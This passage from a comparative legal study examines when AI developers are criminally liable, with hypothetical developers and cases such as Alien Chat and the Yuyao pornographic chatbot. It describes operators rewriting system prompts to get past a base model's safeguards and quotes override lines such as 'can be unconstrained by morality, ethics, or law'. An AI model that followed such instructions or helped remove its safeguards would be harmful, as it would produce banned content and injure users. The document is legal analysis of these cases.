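Most of these defendants were people at the bottom of the chain who had sold or lent a card, not technicians. China Daily's *Guideline targets cybercrime enablers* (2025) reports court figures showing that more than 80 per cent of the defendants were under 35 and a third were under 25. Xie attributes the expansion partly to the targets that police forces had to meet. A student with a bank account in her own name is easy to find, whereas the organisers of the fraud may be abroad. An offence that can be prosecuted without the principal can therefore lead the police to focus on the least important helpers.

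On 28 July 2025 China's highest court, its highest prosecution office and the Ministry of Public Security changed their approach in new guidance of 16 articles, which LexisNexis' *Three Authorities Issue Opinions to Combat Assistance in Cybercrimes* (2025) gives in translation. The guidance tells judges to consider all the circumstances and not to convict on objective facts alone. It also unifies the earlier thresholds for trading in cards and recommends leniency for minors and students whom organisers have drawn in.

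The same guidance calls for severe treatment of organisers, people who provide technical support across borders, and those who use AI to help online crime. *People using AI tech to aid cybercrime will face severe penalties* (Cao, 2025) mentions "deep synthesis", the Chinese term for deepfakes and similar technology. China Daily presents the use of AI as a "serious circumstance", which would be a condition of guilt under Article 287-2, but also quotes a police official who describes the list as situations that call for harsh punishment. On either reading, the guidance concerns helpers who use AI to assist criminals. Developer D would clearly fall under it, but a company that merely offers a general model to the public would not, unless prosecutors could first show that it knew of the crimes.

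Prosecutions for "aiding and abetting crimes" fell by 61.7 per cent in 2025, according to the Supreme People's Procuratorate's *Data shifts highlight nation's rule of law advances* (2026). The phrase refers to the Article 287-2 offence rather than to accessories of every kind, since the Chinese report, Cheng's *最高检:严惩跨境电诈 批捕缅北集中遣返涉诈人员4.8万人* (2026), uses that offence's usual short name. Prosecutors attribute the general fall in crime figures to better prevention, but that can hardly explain so large a drop in one offence when prosecutions overall fell by only 13.9 per cent. A change of policy is the likelier cause, as the authorities had begun to urge restraint in 2024. The policy changed quickly and could change back, so the fall gives developers in China little reassurance.

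### A crime of its own or a lighter form of complicity?

If conduct under Article 287-2 also amounts to another crime, the court must apply the heavier provision. A fraud of 500,000 yuan or more carries ten years to life, so an accessory to it may receive far more than the three-year maximum under Article 287-2, even after the reduction for secondary participants.

Many Chinese scholars think that Article 287-2 makes a form of help a principal offence in its own right. But Zhang Mingkai and Li Hong regard it as merely a sentencing rule for accessories, which applies only if someone has committed the crime that the help was for. Their view protects suppliers better. If the police arrest Developer D's customers before anyone has written to a victim, D has probably committed no offence under the article on Zhang's reading, although the rule on preparing tools for a crime might still apply.

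Courts tend to choose between the two charges by whether the helper had an agreement with the people committing the crime. Yu and Chen cite an empirical study by Pi Yong, who found no conviction under Article 287-2 where the helper knew the details of the crime and had communicated with the people committing it, presumably because such helpers were accomplices to fraud. *帮助信息网络犯罪活动罪的类型化分析与司法适用* (Shi Xiongwen, 2025) also draws the line at conspiracy. But courts are inconsistent. Yu and Chen found cases where one person was convicted of both offences, and others where some members of a group were convicted of fraud and the rest under Article 287-2 for similar help.

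The separate offence also protects some helpers. In China, a technician who knows about a large fraud but has no agreement with the fraudsters may face at most three years in prison, while a German or English court could convict him as an accessory to the fraud itself. Chen Hongbing objects that being an accessory should not depend on collusion or on tailoring a service to the criminals, because an accessory needs only to have contributed to the crime knowingly. On the view of complicity behind this objection, a helper can be an accomplice to fraud if he knew of it and his help broke a law or an industry rule. An AI developer would then need to know the industry rules, and would probably be better off where none exist.

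### Neutral help and AI in Chinese scholarship

The dispute about ordinary business conduct developed in China much as it did in Germany and Japan, but Article 287-2 made it more urgent. Liu Yanhong argued in 2016 that the ordinary theory of complicity could not distinguish neutral help online from other help. Liu also argued that criminalising all assistance to unknown people would impose unsuitable duties on network operators and users, and slow technical development. Defenders of the offence reply that the requirements of "clearly knows" and "serious circumstances" limit it enough. The card cases count against this reply, because judges loosened the first requirement and small sums satisfy the second.

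Zhang Mingkai instead proposes that the judge weigh how imminent the crime was, whether the helper had a duty to protect the victim, how much the help contributed and how certain the helper was that the crime would happen. Nearly every factor would favour acquitting Developer A. The outcome would be less predictable for the host of a chatbot, since the judge could treat a single factor as decisive.

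Prosecutors in Xining charged Lin Xiaoqing, a young lawyer, with fraud and extortion because she had advised a lending company. In an article on her case, Zhou Guangquan of Tsinghua University argued that a court should not infer complicity from a professional's knowledge alone. It should first ask whether the work went beyond ordinary practice and created a risk the law forbids. The prosecutors later withdrew the charges. Germany's Federal Court of Justice (BGH) reasoned similarly about the lawyer who wrote the cum-ex opinions, but that lawyer had misstated the facts.

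Yu and Chen propose a different test, based on how closely the help is tied to the crime. They see internet access and server hosting as so indispensable to online crime that the provider acts as a co-principal. Online storage and payment services come next, and advertising and data transmission have the weakest tie. This ranking is worrying for AI companies, because running a model for a fraudster resembles hosting a server. It is also unconvincing, because online fraud needs a server but seldom a particular one, and a fraudster whom one host rejects can usually rent from another. They do require the helper to understand how the help relates to the crime, which would protect a host that knows nothing about the customer.

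Jiaxin Shi's *Criminal Regulation of AI Crimes* (2025) examines whether Article 287-2 can deal with automated fraud, deepfakes and data theft. One obstacle is that the principal must be using an information network. The stranger who makes illegal images with Developer A's model works offline on a home computer, so Article 287-2 applies at most if he then spreads them online. Even then, A would not "clearly know" of his crime, and none of the specific grounds in the 2019 interpretation fits A. Providers of hosted models are more exposed, because a regulator can warn them and users can report misuse, and a judge may infer knowledge from either. They could also be charged with China's separate offence of refusing network-security duties.

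### Offences limited to criminal tools

Other legislators have defined the offence by the tool supplied instead of the supplier's knowledge. China also did this in 2009 with Article 285(3), which covers anyone who supplies programs or tools made specially for breaking into computers or taking control of them. It also covers anyone who supplies an ordinary program knowing that the recipient is doing such things. Serious circumstances include supplying such a tool 20 times, or five times if it can steal login details for financial accounts. The most serious cases carry up to seven years in prison.

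The leading example is the case of Ye Yuanxing, who wrote a program that tried out stolen user names and passwords in bulk on a shopping website. A court in Hangzhou convicted him, and in 2020 China's highest prosecution office published the case as a guide for others. The program's only purpose was to get past the website's security. A general coding model can also write intrusion software, but it isn't built specially for that, so its maker could be convicted only if they knew about a recipient's intrusions. The position of a developer who trained a model on break-ins and removed its refusals would be much closer to Ye's, unless the intended customers were professional security testers.

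Section 202c of the German Criminal Code punishes anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making or distributing computer programs "whose purpose" is such a crime. Security specialists feared that it would criminalise their testing tools, and a company manager, a university lecturer and a computer user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court. In 2009 the court rejected the complaints as inadmissible because the provision did not affect the complainants. It held that section 202c covers only programs written or altered with an outwardly visible criminal aim, not those merely suitable for crime. The person must also be preparing an offence, at least with conditional intent. Under this reading, makers of general AI models do not commit this offence, even if the models become very good at hacking.

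Section 127 of the German Criminal Code, in force since 2021, applies to people who run an online trading platform whose purpose is to enable or promote certain crimes. It would cover a marketplace for add-ons that produce child abuse images, and prosecutors would avoid the difficulties they had with the darknet forum in the Munich case. A general site for sharing AI models does not have such a purpose, even if some users upload illegal add-ons.

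An English offence fits Developer D almost exactly. Under section 7 of the Fraud Act 2006, it is a crime to make or supply an article, including a computer program, knowing that it is designed or adapted for fraud, or intending it to be used for fraud. The maximum sentence is ten years. Zak Coyne ran LabHost, which sold subscribers ready-made copies of banks' websites for collecting customers' details. In 2025 he was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison after admitting this offence and others, including encouraging or assisting crime. D, who sells a model trained on successful scams, does much the same thing.

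The British government included a similar offence for AI in its Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The offence covers making, adapting, possessing or supplying a program made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images, and the maximum sentence is five years in prison. Developer A would not be guilty, because it made its image model for general use, but the stranger who adapted the model for illegal images would be, even before generating any. In November 2025 the government proposed allowing approved testers to check whether models produce such images.

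Japan's Penal Code has punished the makers and suppliers of harmful programs since 2011. The offence covers programs that, without good reason, give a computer improper commands that go against its user's intention. In 2017 a web designer put a script called Coinhive on his site that used visitors' processors, without telling them, to generate cryptocurrency for him. The Tokyo High Court fined him 100,000 yen, but the Supreme Court acquitted him in January 2022. It accepted that the script acted against visitors' intentions but did not consider it improper, because it slowed their computers only slightly and was comparable to online advertising.

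This offence seldom applies to AI developers, because a model that writes a virus on request does what its user intends. The user commits the crime by making the virus. In 2024 a Tokyo court gave a man from Kawasaki a suspended sentence for creating ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until a ransom is paid, with generative AI services. To charge the providers of those services, a prosecutor would have to rely on the rules on accessories and the Winny test.

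### Belief in England and probability in New York

Sections 44 to 46 of the English *Serious Crime Act 2007* apply to every kind of help. Section 44 makes it an offence to do something capable of encouraging or assisting a crime with the intention of encouraging or assisting it. A court cannot infer this intention merely because the help was foreseeable. Section 45 instead requires the person to believe that the offence will be committed and that their act will encourage or assist it. Section 46 covers people who believe that one or more of several offences will be committed but do not know which.

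No crime has to follow, and the maximum penalty is usually the same as for the crime that the help was meant for. If the police arrest Developer D's customers the day after the sale, D has already committed the section 45 offence. Since D knows that the buyers are fraudsters, the prosecutor could easily prove both beliefs.

The case of Omar Sadique shows how the Act applies to a lawful product. He supplied chemicals that are legal to sell but that drug dealers use to dilute cocaine and other drugs. In 2011 the Court of Appeal rejected the argument that section 46 was too vague to be compatible with the European Convention on Human Rights, as the London Criminal Courts Solicitors' Association notes in *R v (1) OMAR SADIQUE (2) ZAKIR HUSSAIN (2011)*. The court upheld his conviction two years later. The House of Commons Justice Committee's *Post-legislative scrutiny of Part 2 of SCA 2007* (2013)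 repeated the judges' description of the drafting as "tortuous".

It is harder to say whether Developer A also commits the section 45 offence. Suppose, as before, that 200,000 people download its image model and one in 10,000 tries to make abuse images. The chance that nobody tries is about two in a billion. If A's filters block three-quarters of the attempts, the chance that nobody succeeds is still below one per cent. In the law of handling stolen goods, English judges treat a person as believing something when no other reasonable conclusion is possible, and A seems to be in that position. A would lack that belief only if its filters were much better or its model had far fewer users. If, on average, one attempt succeeded for every 400,000 downloads, there would be a 61 per cent chance that nobody made abuse images with the model, and A could honestly say that it did not believe the crime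 would happen.

The wording of the Act does not help A much. A prosecutor only has to show that A believed somebody would do the prohibited act, not that A knew who. It is even enough for A to believe that the offence will be committed if certain conditions are met, such as a user removing the filters. The Act's rule that foreseeability does not amount to intention applies only to section 44.

A's best argument concerns the word "act". If each download is a separate act of supply, A believes each time that the chance of helping a criminal is tiny, and so lacks the required belief. If the single upload is the act, A is practically certain that it will help a criminal. A shop that sold the same model to 200,000 customers one at a time would then be innocent, while a developer who published it once would not. This odd result gives a judge good reason to require a belief about a particular user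 or a group with a marked criminal element, such as Sadique's customers. The bare wording, however, favours the prosecutor. No English court appears to have ruled on the point.

If A does believe that an offence will be committed, it has a defence under section 50 if it acted reasonably in the circumstances it knew of or reasonably believed to exist. The court must consider how serious the expected offence is and what purpose the defendant claims to have had. A motorist who moves over to let a speeding driver pass helps him break the limit, but she acts reasonably. A could point to the model's lawful uses, its filters and the small proportion of users who offend. Unlike the Japanese court's test, section 50 lets judges and juries weigh a product's usefulness directly.

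But A must prove the defence, and the Act does not specify how many abuse images a useful model may be expected to cause. A jury might well be reluctant to call any number reasonable. In Germany and Japan, by contrast, the prosecution must show that the supplier went beyond the tolerated risk. English prosecutors are unlikely to charge the publisher of a well-protected model, so the danger to that publisher is small in practice. It is greater for a developer who releases a model without filters and can justify doing so only by a general belief in openness.

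In New York, a person commits criminal facilitation if she believes it probable that she is helping someone who intends to commit a crime, gives him the means or opportunity to commit it, and does in fact help him commit a felony. Facilitation is normally a misdemeanour, but it is a felony if she believes that he intends one of the most serious felonies, such as murder, and he goes on to commit it.

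New York's reference to "a person who intends to commit a crime" protects Developer A better than the English Act does. A does not think it probable that any individual downloader is a criminal, so it makes no difference that one of them almost certainly is. By contrast, New York prosecutors could convict D of facilitation without proving that D wanted the frauds to succeed, provided that a customer used the model to steal more than 1,000 dollars, which is a felony there.

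### Help that nobody uses

The table shows which offences could still apply to D if the police arrested D's customers before they used the scam model. It also shows how the same offences apply to A after the stranger has made his illegal images.

| Offence | Developer D, before any fraud | Developer A, after the illegal images |
|---|---|---|
| China, Article 287-2 | Doubtful, since nobody has yet committed the fraud | Not guilty |
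| China, Article 285(3) | Not guilty; the model does not break into computers | Not guilty |
| England, Serious Crime Act, section 45 | Guilty | Open, subject to the defence of reasonableness |
| England, Fraud Act, section 7 | Guilty | Not applicable |
| New York, criminal facilitation | Not guilty until a felony follows | Not guilty |
| Germany, section 202c | Not guilty; fraud is not a data offence | Not guilty |
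| Japan, harmful programs | Not guilty | Not guilty |

Germany and Japan leave D unpunished here, although D has done everything a seller can do. Whether a fraud follows depends on the buyers and on how quickly the police act, and neither makes D less blameworthy. An offence like section 7 of the Fraud Act covers D's conduct and puts little burden on honest developers, because the prosecutor must prove that the supplier knew the tool was designed for fraud or intended it to be used for fraud.

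The case for punishing unused help is weaker when the tool is ordinary. A shopkeeper who wrongly believes that a customer is a burglar commits the section 45 offence by selling him a screwdriver, even if the customer only wants to repair a shelf. The sale harms nobody, and the prosecution's case rests almost entirely on what the shopkeeper thought. The same would be true of an engineer who wrote to a colleague that a customer was surely a fraudster, left the account open and turned out to be wrong. The message would be the main evidence against the engineer, so a cautious company would tell its staff not to write such messages.

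## When the developer is charged as the principal

Most of the offences described so far depend on a crime that somebody else commits, or that the supplier expects them to commit. A prosecutor doesn't need that other crime if he can show that the developer committed one himself. If the developer made or distributed something that the law bans, it hardly matters whether his customers broke the law. If his carelessness injured or killed somebody, he answers for that carelessness even though he never meant to help a criminal.

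Chinese courts have taken the first approach against the makers of two AI services. Prosecutors have long used the second approach against makers of cars and household products, but no court in the five systems appears to have convicted an AI developer under it.

### The evidence against Alien Chat

Alien Chat was a companion app that its makers advertised to young people as a source of intimacy and emotional support. *AI software under lens for facilitating porn talk* (Cao, 2026) reports that a Shanghai company launched it in May 2023 on top of an overseas language model. Users complained to the authorities, and in April 2024 police arrested the developer and the operator. By then the app had 116,000 registered users, 24,000 of them paying, and had collected 3.63 million yuan (about 520,000 dollars) in membership fees.

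Police examiners picked 150 paying users at random and checked 12,495 segments of their chats. They judged 3,618 segments obscene, about 29 per cent. These came from the chats of 141 of the 150 users, according to the Yangtse Evening Post's *国内首例AI服务提供者涉黄案”二审宣判，法院改判两被告人犯制作、传播淫秽物品牟利罪，刑期未变* (2026). As with Winny, the share of misuse depends on whether one counts content or people. The sample left out the 92,000 users who paid nothing, so it is weak evidence about the app as a whole.

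In September 2025 the Xuhui District People's Court in Shanghai sentenced the developer to four years in prison and the operator to 18 months for producing obscene material for profit. The judges' reasoning could be useful elsewhere only for content that the local law also bans, such as images of child abuse. China bans pornographic writing even for adults, but a German company may sell it to adults if it keeps children out. The ruling is therefore only partly the "practical template" for other legal systems that ComplexDiscovery, a trade publication on legal technology, describes.

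### Why new instructions counted as production

The judges held that the defendants had produced the chats, though neither had written any of them, because they had written and repeatedly rewritten the system prompt. *China's First AI Pornography Case Is Adjourned at Second-Instance Trial* (Zhang, 2026) quotes two phrases from the prompt, "explicit sexual content is allowed" and "can be unconstrained by morality, ethics, or law". The judges took these as proof of intent. They also found that the defendants had changed the prompt to make sexual conversations smoother, and that the model would not have kept producing obscene text without the changes. The company reviewed the characters' background stories but not their chats with users.

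The judges also relied on administrative law. China's interim measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, make the provider of a service responsible for generated content as its producer. This is the weakest part of the reasoning, because the measures are meant to decide who must supervise content, and they apply to every provider of a public chatbot, including one that does all it can to block obscene output. If they also determined who had produced the content for the purposes of criminal law, Developer B would be the producer of whatever a user managed to extract from its chatbot, and only B's lack of intent would protect it from conviction.

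The developer's lawyer, Zhou Xiaoyang, disputed the finding on causation. He argued that the foreign models of the time were prone to pornographic answers anyway, and that his client had edited the prompt to make the characters livelier and more responsive to users' emotional needs. The South China Morning Post's *Jailed Chinese AI chatbot developers appeal in landmark pornography case* quotes a line of the prompt stating that "explicit sexual content" was "expected", which is hard to reconcile with that purpose. But the line does not prove that the model would have refused to produce obscene content without it.

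Zhou asked the appeal court for an experiment. In principle, the test would be a simple matter of sending the model the same user messages many times, with and without the disputed instructions, and counting the obscene replies. If 29 per cent were obscene with the instructions and two per cent without them, the trial judges were right about the cause. If the figure without them were 25 per cent, the instructions would explain only four of the 29 percentage points, and the developer would look more like someone who had failed to restrain a model that already produced obscene replies. Expert testimony is a poor substitute, especially as companies regularly replace their models and an expert may be describing a different version from the one the app used.

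### Makers and helpers

Yan Erpeng, a law professor at Hainan University, told the Beijing News that developers provide a tool and at most "help users" generate pornographic content. He questioned punishing the helpers when nobody had charged the users.

If Yan is right, the defendants probably committed no crime under Article 363, the provision on obscene material, because their customers did not act for profit and so were not principals. Calling the developers producers avoids this problem by making them principals themselves. The judges may have chosen the label partly for this reason, but the result is not absurd, since a publisher who commissions pornography from a ghostwriter also produces it, although he writes nothing himself.

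Judges in civil copyright cases have also disagreed about who makes the copy when a machine copies on request. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a cable company let subscribers record programmes on its own computers, and an American appeals court held that the subscriber who pressed the button made the copy. In 2011 Japan's Supreme Court held that a company that recorded television programmes remotely for customers made the copies itself, because it received the broadcasts and fed them into the recorders, and no customer could have copied anything without that step. The Shanghai judges reasoned much as the Japanese court did. On the American approach, there would be a stronger case for treating Alien Chat's users as the producers, since each of them typed the messages that led to the text.

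A second Chinese court has explained its view of production more fully. In 2026 the court in Yuyao, Zhejiang province, convicted six people who had built an AI service for pornographic chat and images. The leading defendant, Zheng, had been an AI programmer at a large games company. According to Legal Daily's *训练”AI模型输出淫秽图片牟利，开发者获刑* (2026), he came across a foreign sex chatbot in July 2024 and put together a team to make something similar. They rewrote system prompts to get past the base model's safeguards, wrote character cards that steered users towards sexual scenes, and added an image generator. From January 2025 they sold access on a foreign platform. Customers bought points and spent them on pictures.

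The service generated more than 370,000 still images and 6,000 animated ones, and earned about 170,000 yuan. Examiners judged more than 9,000 of a random sample of 12,500 still images obscene. The defendants pointed out that customers had chosen the characters and typed the requests. The court replied that customers could act only within a framework the defendants had built, that the defendants had substantial control over the output, and that their conduct had directly caused it. The court defined production as expressing particular ideas or feelings in obscene material by conceiving, designing or arranging it. The six defendants received sentences ranging from three years and one month to three years and ten months, and none appealed.

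This definition fits someone who designs a pornographic service better than someone who merely fails to filter one. The idea of a framework is less helpful, because users of every app act within limits its designers have set. Zheng's framework was different because he had removed the safeguards against obscene images and built it to produce them.

In a Chinese civil case, the court gave more weight to developers' limited control over AI responses. Sixth Tone reports that a user sued because a chatbot had given him false information and offered compensation. The court rejected strict liability for the developer, partly because of that limited control. The two views are compatible, because a developer can seldom predict a particular response but can make a whole class of responses much more likely, and the developers in the criminal cases had done that deliberately.

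The length of the sentences is another difficulty, because thresholds based on the number of items lose much of their meaning when a machine can produce in an afternoon what once took a printer months. The Yuyao judge, Zhu Zhanglin, acknowledged this. She wanted courts to distinguish mass production from generation on request, and open distribution from closed exchanges, and to discount numbers that only reflect the speed of the technology. Chinese courts may not have applied that advice consistently so far. Zheng's team earned less than a twentieth of what Alien Chat took in fees, yet every member received at least twice the sentence of Alien Chat's operator.

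### Private chats and the appeal

Zhou also argued that Alien Chat's conversations harmed nobody, because each took place between one user and a machine and the users had steered it. The trial judges accepted that the chats lacked the features of dissemination, but found the social harm serious because of the number of customers, the quantity of obscene text and the income. By choosing "producing" over "disseminating", they could convict without finding that anything had spread.

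The authorities had changed their minds about this distinction throughout the case. Liu (2026), in *国内首起AI开发者涉黄获刑案二审宣判，罪名微调、刑期不变*, traces the charges against the developer:

| Stage | Charge |
|---|---|
| Police open the case | Illegally using an information network |
| Police detain the developer | Producing obscene material for profit |
| Prosecutors approve the arrest | Producing and disseminating; illegally using an information network |
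| Police pass the file to prosecutors | Producing; illegally using an information network |
| Prosecutors bring the case to court | Disseminating |
| Trial court, September 2025 | Producing |
| Appeal court, December 2026 | Producing and disseminating |

The appeal opened at the Shanghai No. 1 Intermediate People's Court on 14 January 2026, and the judges adjourned it because of the technical questions. At the second hearing, on 21 May, an expert the court had found testified mainly about whether the large model had obvious defects, according to NetEase's *大量用户跟AI聊天内容“涉黄”，App开发者、运营者被判刑* (2026). On 3 December the court announced its final judgment, which changed the offence to producing and disseminating obscene material for profit but left both sentences unchanged.

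The newspapers learned the result from the defendants' relatives and lawyers, who did not pass on the judges' reasons. Article 363 lists producing and disseminating as alternative forms of one offence with one range of penalties, so the new label did not require a new sentence. Chinese appeal courts also may not increase a sentence when only the defendant has appealed. The change could still matter a great deal to other companies. If sending text to one paying user at a time is dissemination, a prosecutor need only show that the provider knowingly supplied the text, not that he shaped it. A host that learned of obscene output and let it continue for the fees would then be at risk even if it had rewritten nothing.

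A private exchange can also count as distribution outside China. In *R v Smith* (2012), the English Court of Appeal held that a man who had typed obscene messages to one person in an online chat could be guilty of publishing them. Japan's Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that the operators of a pornography site had distributed its videos, even though each transmission began only when a customer clicked to download. Both rulings concerned material made by people, but a court could easily extend them to an app that generates text or pictures on demand.

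### People who sell the tool

It's harder to call someone a producer if he sells the software and his customers run it. CCTV News's *央视起底“AI脱衣”黑色产业链，普通生活照被生成不雅照* (2026) describes a case from Beijing's Haidian district. The defendant had taken a foreign company's open-source image model, trained it further on selected keywords and packaged the result as a tool for "undressing" people in photographs. From August 2023 he offered it in online groups, along with lessons, examples and ready-made prompts. The first group had 27,000 members. The price rose from a little over 60 yuan to 168. Several thousand people bought it, and he earned more than 100,000 yuan.

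In an earlier case from the same district, a technician altered photographs himself to make the people in them appear nude, and sold nearly 7,000 pictures at 1.5 yuan each to 351 customers. He was clearly the producer. The seller of the tool earned ten times as much and probably caused more harm, but his customers chose whose photographs to alter and ran the software without him. Some of them took orders for pictures at a few yuan each. The seller could be an accessory to their crimes, but not to the acts of customers who kept the pictures to themselves and broke no law.

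Prosecutors can also treat such a seller as a principal by charging him with illegally using an information network, the offence the Shanghai police first considered against Alien Chat. It covers setting up online groups for criminal purposes and posting offers of obscene material. The seller commits it by running his groups, whatever the members do afterwards. The OECD's *AI Systems Used for Large-Scale Production and Distribution of Obscene Content*, a machine-written entry in its AI incident database, records that Chinese courts have convicted sellers of AI tools and tutorials for making pornography. The entry does not name the courts or give the sentences, so it is weak evidence of how judges classify the sellers.

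The trade in finished pictures causes fewer legal problems. *Calls grow to curb obscene content generated by AI* (Cao, 2026) reports that in April 2026 police in Jinhua, also in Zhejiang, detained eight people who used AI models to draw obscene pictures of popular cartoon characters to order. Legal Daily's *7人卖13万张国漫淫秽图非法获利16万7人用AI制售国漫角色淫秽图获刑* (2026) reports that by November a court had convicted seven people of selling some 130,000 such pictures for about 160,000 yuan. They were users of AI, and the same rules would have applied if they had drawn the pictures by hand.

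These cases suggest a rough line between making and helping, which depends on two facts about the developer:

| | Set the system up for banned content | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Operates the service when the user makes the request | Alien Chat, the Yuyao six, Developer C | Developer B |
| Has handed over the software | The Haidian seller, Developer D | Developer A |

The two Chinese courts that explained why developers were producers dealt only with cases in the top left-hand box. There the developer chose the kind of content in advance and was still running the service when it appeared, so "producer" is a fair description. In the bottom left-hand box, the rules on accessories or a separate offence fit better. On the right-hand side, nobody should be a producer merely because the output was illegal, though this is less clear for a host that notices illegal output and carries on.

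### Harm through carelessness

Prosecutors have a different basis for treating a developer as the principal when someone is killed or injured. German law punishes negligent killing with up to five years in prison and also punishes negligent injury. German lawyers do not distinguish principals from accessories for these offences, so anyone who breaches a duty of care and thereby causes a foreseeable death is a principal, however many other people contributed. Article 25 of China's Criminal Law leads to much the same result, because people who commit a negligent crime together are not joint offenders and courts punish each for his own offence.

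A prosecutor who charges the developer as the principal in a negligence offence does not have to prove that the developer aided anyone, that a user committed a crime, or that the developer wanted, accepted or even thought of the harm. But he must prove more about causation. An accessory's help need only have made the crime easier, while a negligent developer's mistake must have caused the death or injury. In Germany, the court must also be satisfied that proper care would have prevented it. Prosecutors can bring this charge only where the legislature has made carelessness a crime, which covers killing and injury but generally not fraud or making obscene pictures.

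In *If Robots Cause Harm, Who Is to Blame?* (2016), Sabine Gless, Emily Silverman and Thomas Weigend applied German and American negligence law to self-driving cars. They argued that a manufacturer cannot excuse itself by saying it could not foresee what a learning machine would do, because the unpredictability is itself foreseeable. Since this reasoning alone would make almost any release of such a machine negligent, they proposed limiting liability to people who had failed to take reasonable measures against the risk, arguing that society accepts some danger in return for the technology's benefits. It is hard to know which measures are reasonable before a court or authority has decided.

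Germany's leading case on dangerous products concerned a leather spray. From late 1980 its manufacturer received reports that users had trouble breathing, which was sometimes life-threatening. At a meeting in May 1981, the company's chemist told the managers that he had found no toxic ingredient, and they decided to improve the warnings but not to recall the spray. In 1990 the BGH upheld convictions for negligent injury, and for intentional injury where people fell ill after the meeting, because by then the managers knew of the danger. Although nobody ever identified the harmful substance, the court accepted that the spray was the cause because it could exclude the alternatives. A developer whose chatbot repeatedly gave dangerous medical advice could not expect to escape liability by showing that no engineer understood why the chatbot gave it.

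American prosecutors have had less success against manufacturers. In August 1978 a van hit a Ford Pinto from behind in Indiana, the car's petrol tank caught fire, and three young women died. A grand jury indicted Ford for reckless homicide, which requires more than negligence. The car dated from 1973, before the statute existed, so the judge confined the case largely to Ford's failure to warn owners or repair their cars in the 41 days between a change in the law and the accident. Ford had already announced a recall that June, and its lawyers argued that it had worked as fast as it could and that no small car would have survived the collision. The jury acquitted Ford in March 1980.

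The acquittal shows how much depends on what a company could still do after learning of the danger, but it doesn't rule out recklessness about a design. Ford had to manufacture parts and write to more than a million owners. The host of an AI model can often change a filter the same day, so 41 days of inaction by the host would look much worse. The publisher of an open-weight model is closer to Ford, and may be able to do even less, because it does not know who has the files.

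The case closest to AI did not lead to charges against the company. In March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been watching a television show on her phone. Federal investigators later found that the software had detected Herzberg more than five seconds before the impact but kept reclassifying her, and that its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to be off whenever the computer was driving. In 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case said she saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

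The decision contains little reasoning and is not binding. The outcome is still uncomfortable, because the engineers' choices left Vasquez's attention as the only safeguard, yet she alone faced charges. Her lapse was easy to prove, while the company's was spread over several teams. Arizona law might have supported a case against Uber, but the prosecutor would have had to show that the company's conduct was a gross departure from what a reasonable developer would have done at a time when the industry had hardly any settled practice.

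The penalties can be far heavier if the defendant understood that lives were at stake. In *People v. Knoller* (2007), the California Supreme Court considered the case of Marjorie Knoller, whose two very large dogs had mauled a neighbour, Diane Whipple, to death in the corridor of a San Francisco apartment building. A veterinarian had warned in writing that the dogs were dangerous, and there had been about thirty earlier incidents. Knoller did not want anyone to die, but she was charged with murder, and as the principal, because a dog cannot commit a crime that its owner might aid.

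The lower courts disagreed about what she had to know. The trial judge required awareness of a high probability of death, while the court of appeal required only awareness of a risk of serious injury. The supreme court rejected both standards and held that a person is guilty of murder if she knows that her conduct endangers another's life and acts in conscious disregard of that danger. The trial court later restored the murder conviction and sentenced her to 15 years to life. Managers who released a medical chatbot despite test results showing that its advice would kill some patients could, in theory, face the same charge in California. They would reply that drugs and cars also kill some users, and that a product that saves more people than it harms isn't comparable to an uncontrolled dog.

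### Developers B and C

Even if a court called Developer B the producer of its chatbot's answers to the future gunman, that would not help the prosecutor, because the crime is the shooting. Under the first approach, B would be at risk only if the text itself were illegal. If a user tricked the chatbot into writing obscene stories, the Yuyao conviction would still be no precedent against B, because the defendants in that case overcame someone else's safeguards, whereas here the user would have overcome B's.

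Negligence is the more serious danger. If nobody at B saw the conversation, the carelessness must lie in the design, for instance in releasing the chatbot without testing whether it would help someone plan an attack. The prosecutor must then show that this carelessness caused the deaths, even though the gunman himself decided to kill. English judges regard a free and deliberate act by an informed adult as breaking the chain of causation. The House of Lords confirmed this in *R v Kennedy (No 2)* (2007), where a drug dealer was not guilty of manslaughter after his customer injected himself and died. That rule probably protects B's staff from a manslaughter charge in England.

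German and American courts are less strict about this. The Karlsruhe court that convicted the darknet forum's operator of aiding arms sales also convicted him of negligently killing the nine people shot in Munich, and sentenced him to six years in all. In 2024 Michigan juries convicted Jennifer and James Crumbley of involuntary manslaughter for the deaths of four pupils, whom their son had shot with a pistol they had bought for him and not kept out of his reach. None of these defendants intended a killing, and the killer's free choice did not protect them in either country. But each had helped the killer get a gun, whereas B supplied information that the gunman could have found in a library, and a prosecutor would struggle to prove that he would not have killed without it.

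B is more exposed to being charged as the principal when no criminal is involved. Suppose the chatbot tells users to combine two medicines that are deadly together, and B's engineers receive several reports of the fault but do not fix it before somebody dies. The law of accessories does not apply, because nobody committed a crime that B could have helped. In Germany the engineers would be in much the same position as the managers of the leather-spray company. If a doctor should have noticed the error before giving the medicine, the doctor and the engineers could each be guilty of their own negligence.

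Developer C, who rewrote another firm's system prompt to obtain banned content and sold the result, would almost certainly be convicted in China as a producer and probably now as a disseminator too. C's case is easier than Alien Chat's because in the example the base model refused such content beforehand, so causation is not in dispute. Elsewhere the outcome depends on what is banned. If the content is child abuse images, German and English law punish both making and supplying them, and C would be a principal at least for supplying them, even if a court did not regard C as their maker.

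Carelessness adds little to the case against C if the only harm is the content itself. It would matter more if C's changes had a side effect. A prompt that tells a model to ignore morality and law may also weaken its refusal to encourage suicide, and a lonely customer might die after following its advice. C would not have intended this, but would have switched off a safeguard somebody else had installed, as Uber's engineers did with the emergency brake, and a prosecutor would ask what C had put in its place. The firm that trained the model could point to the refusals it had built in, unless it knew how easily a few lines of instructions could remove them.

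## Misuse the provider can see: continuing to serve and failing to report

When a user commits a crime, the host of an AI model may be accused of continuing to help him after learning what he was planning, or of failing to stop him or warn anybody. Continued help falls under the ordinary rules on accessories. Inaction is a crime only if the law imposed a duty to act, and most legal systems impose such duties sparingly.

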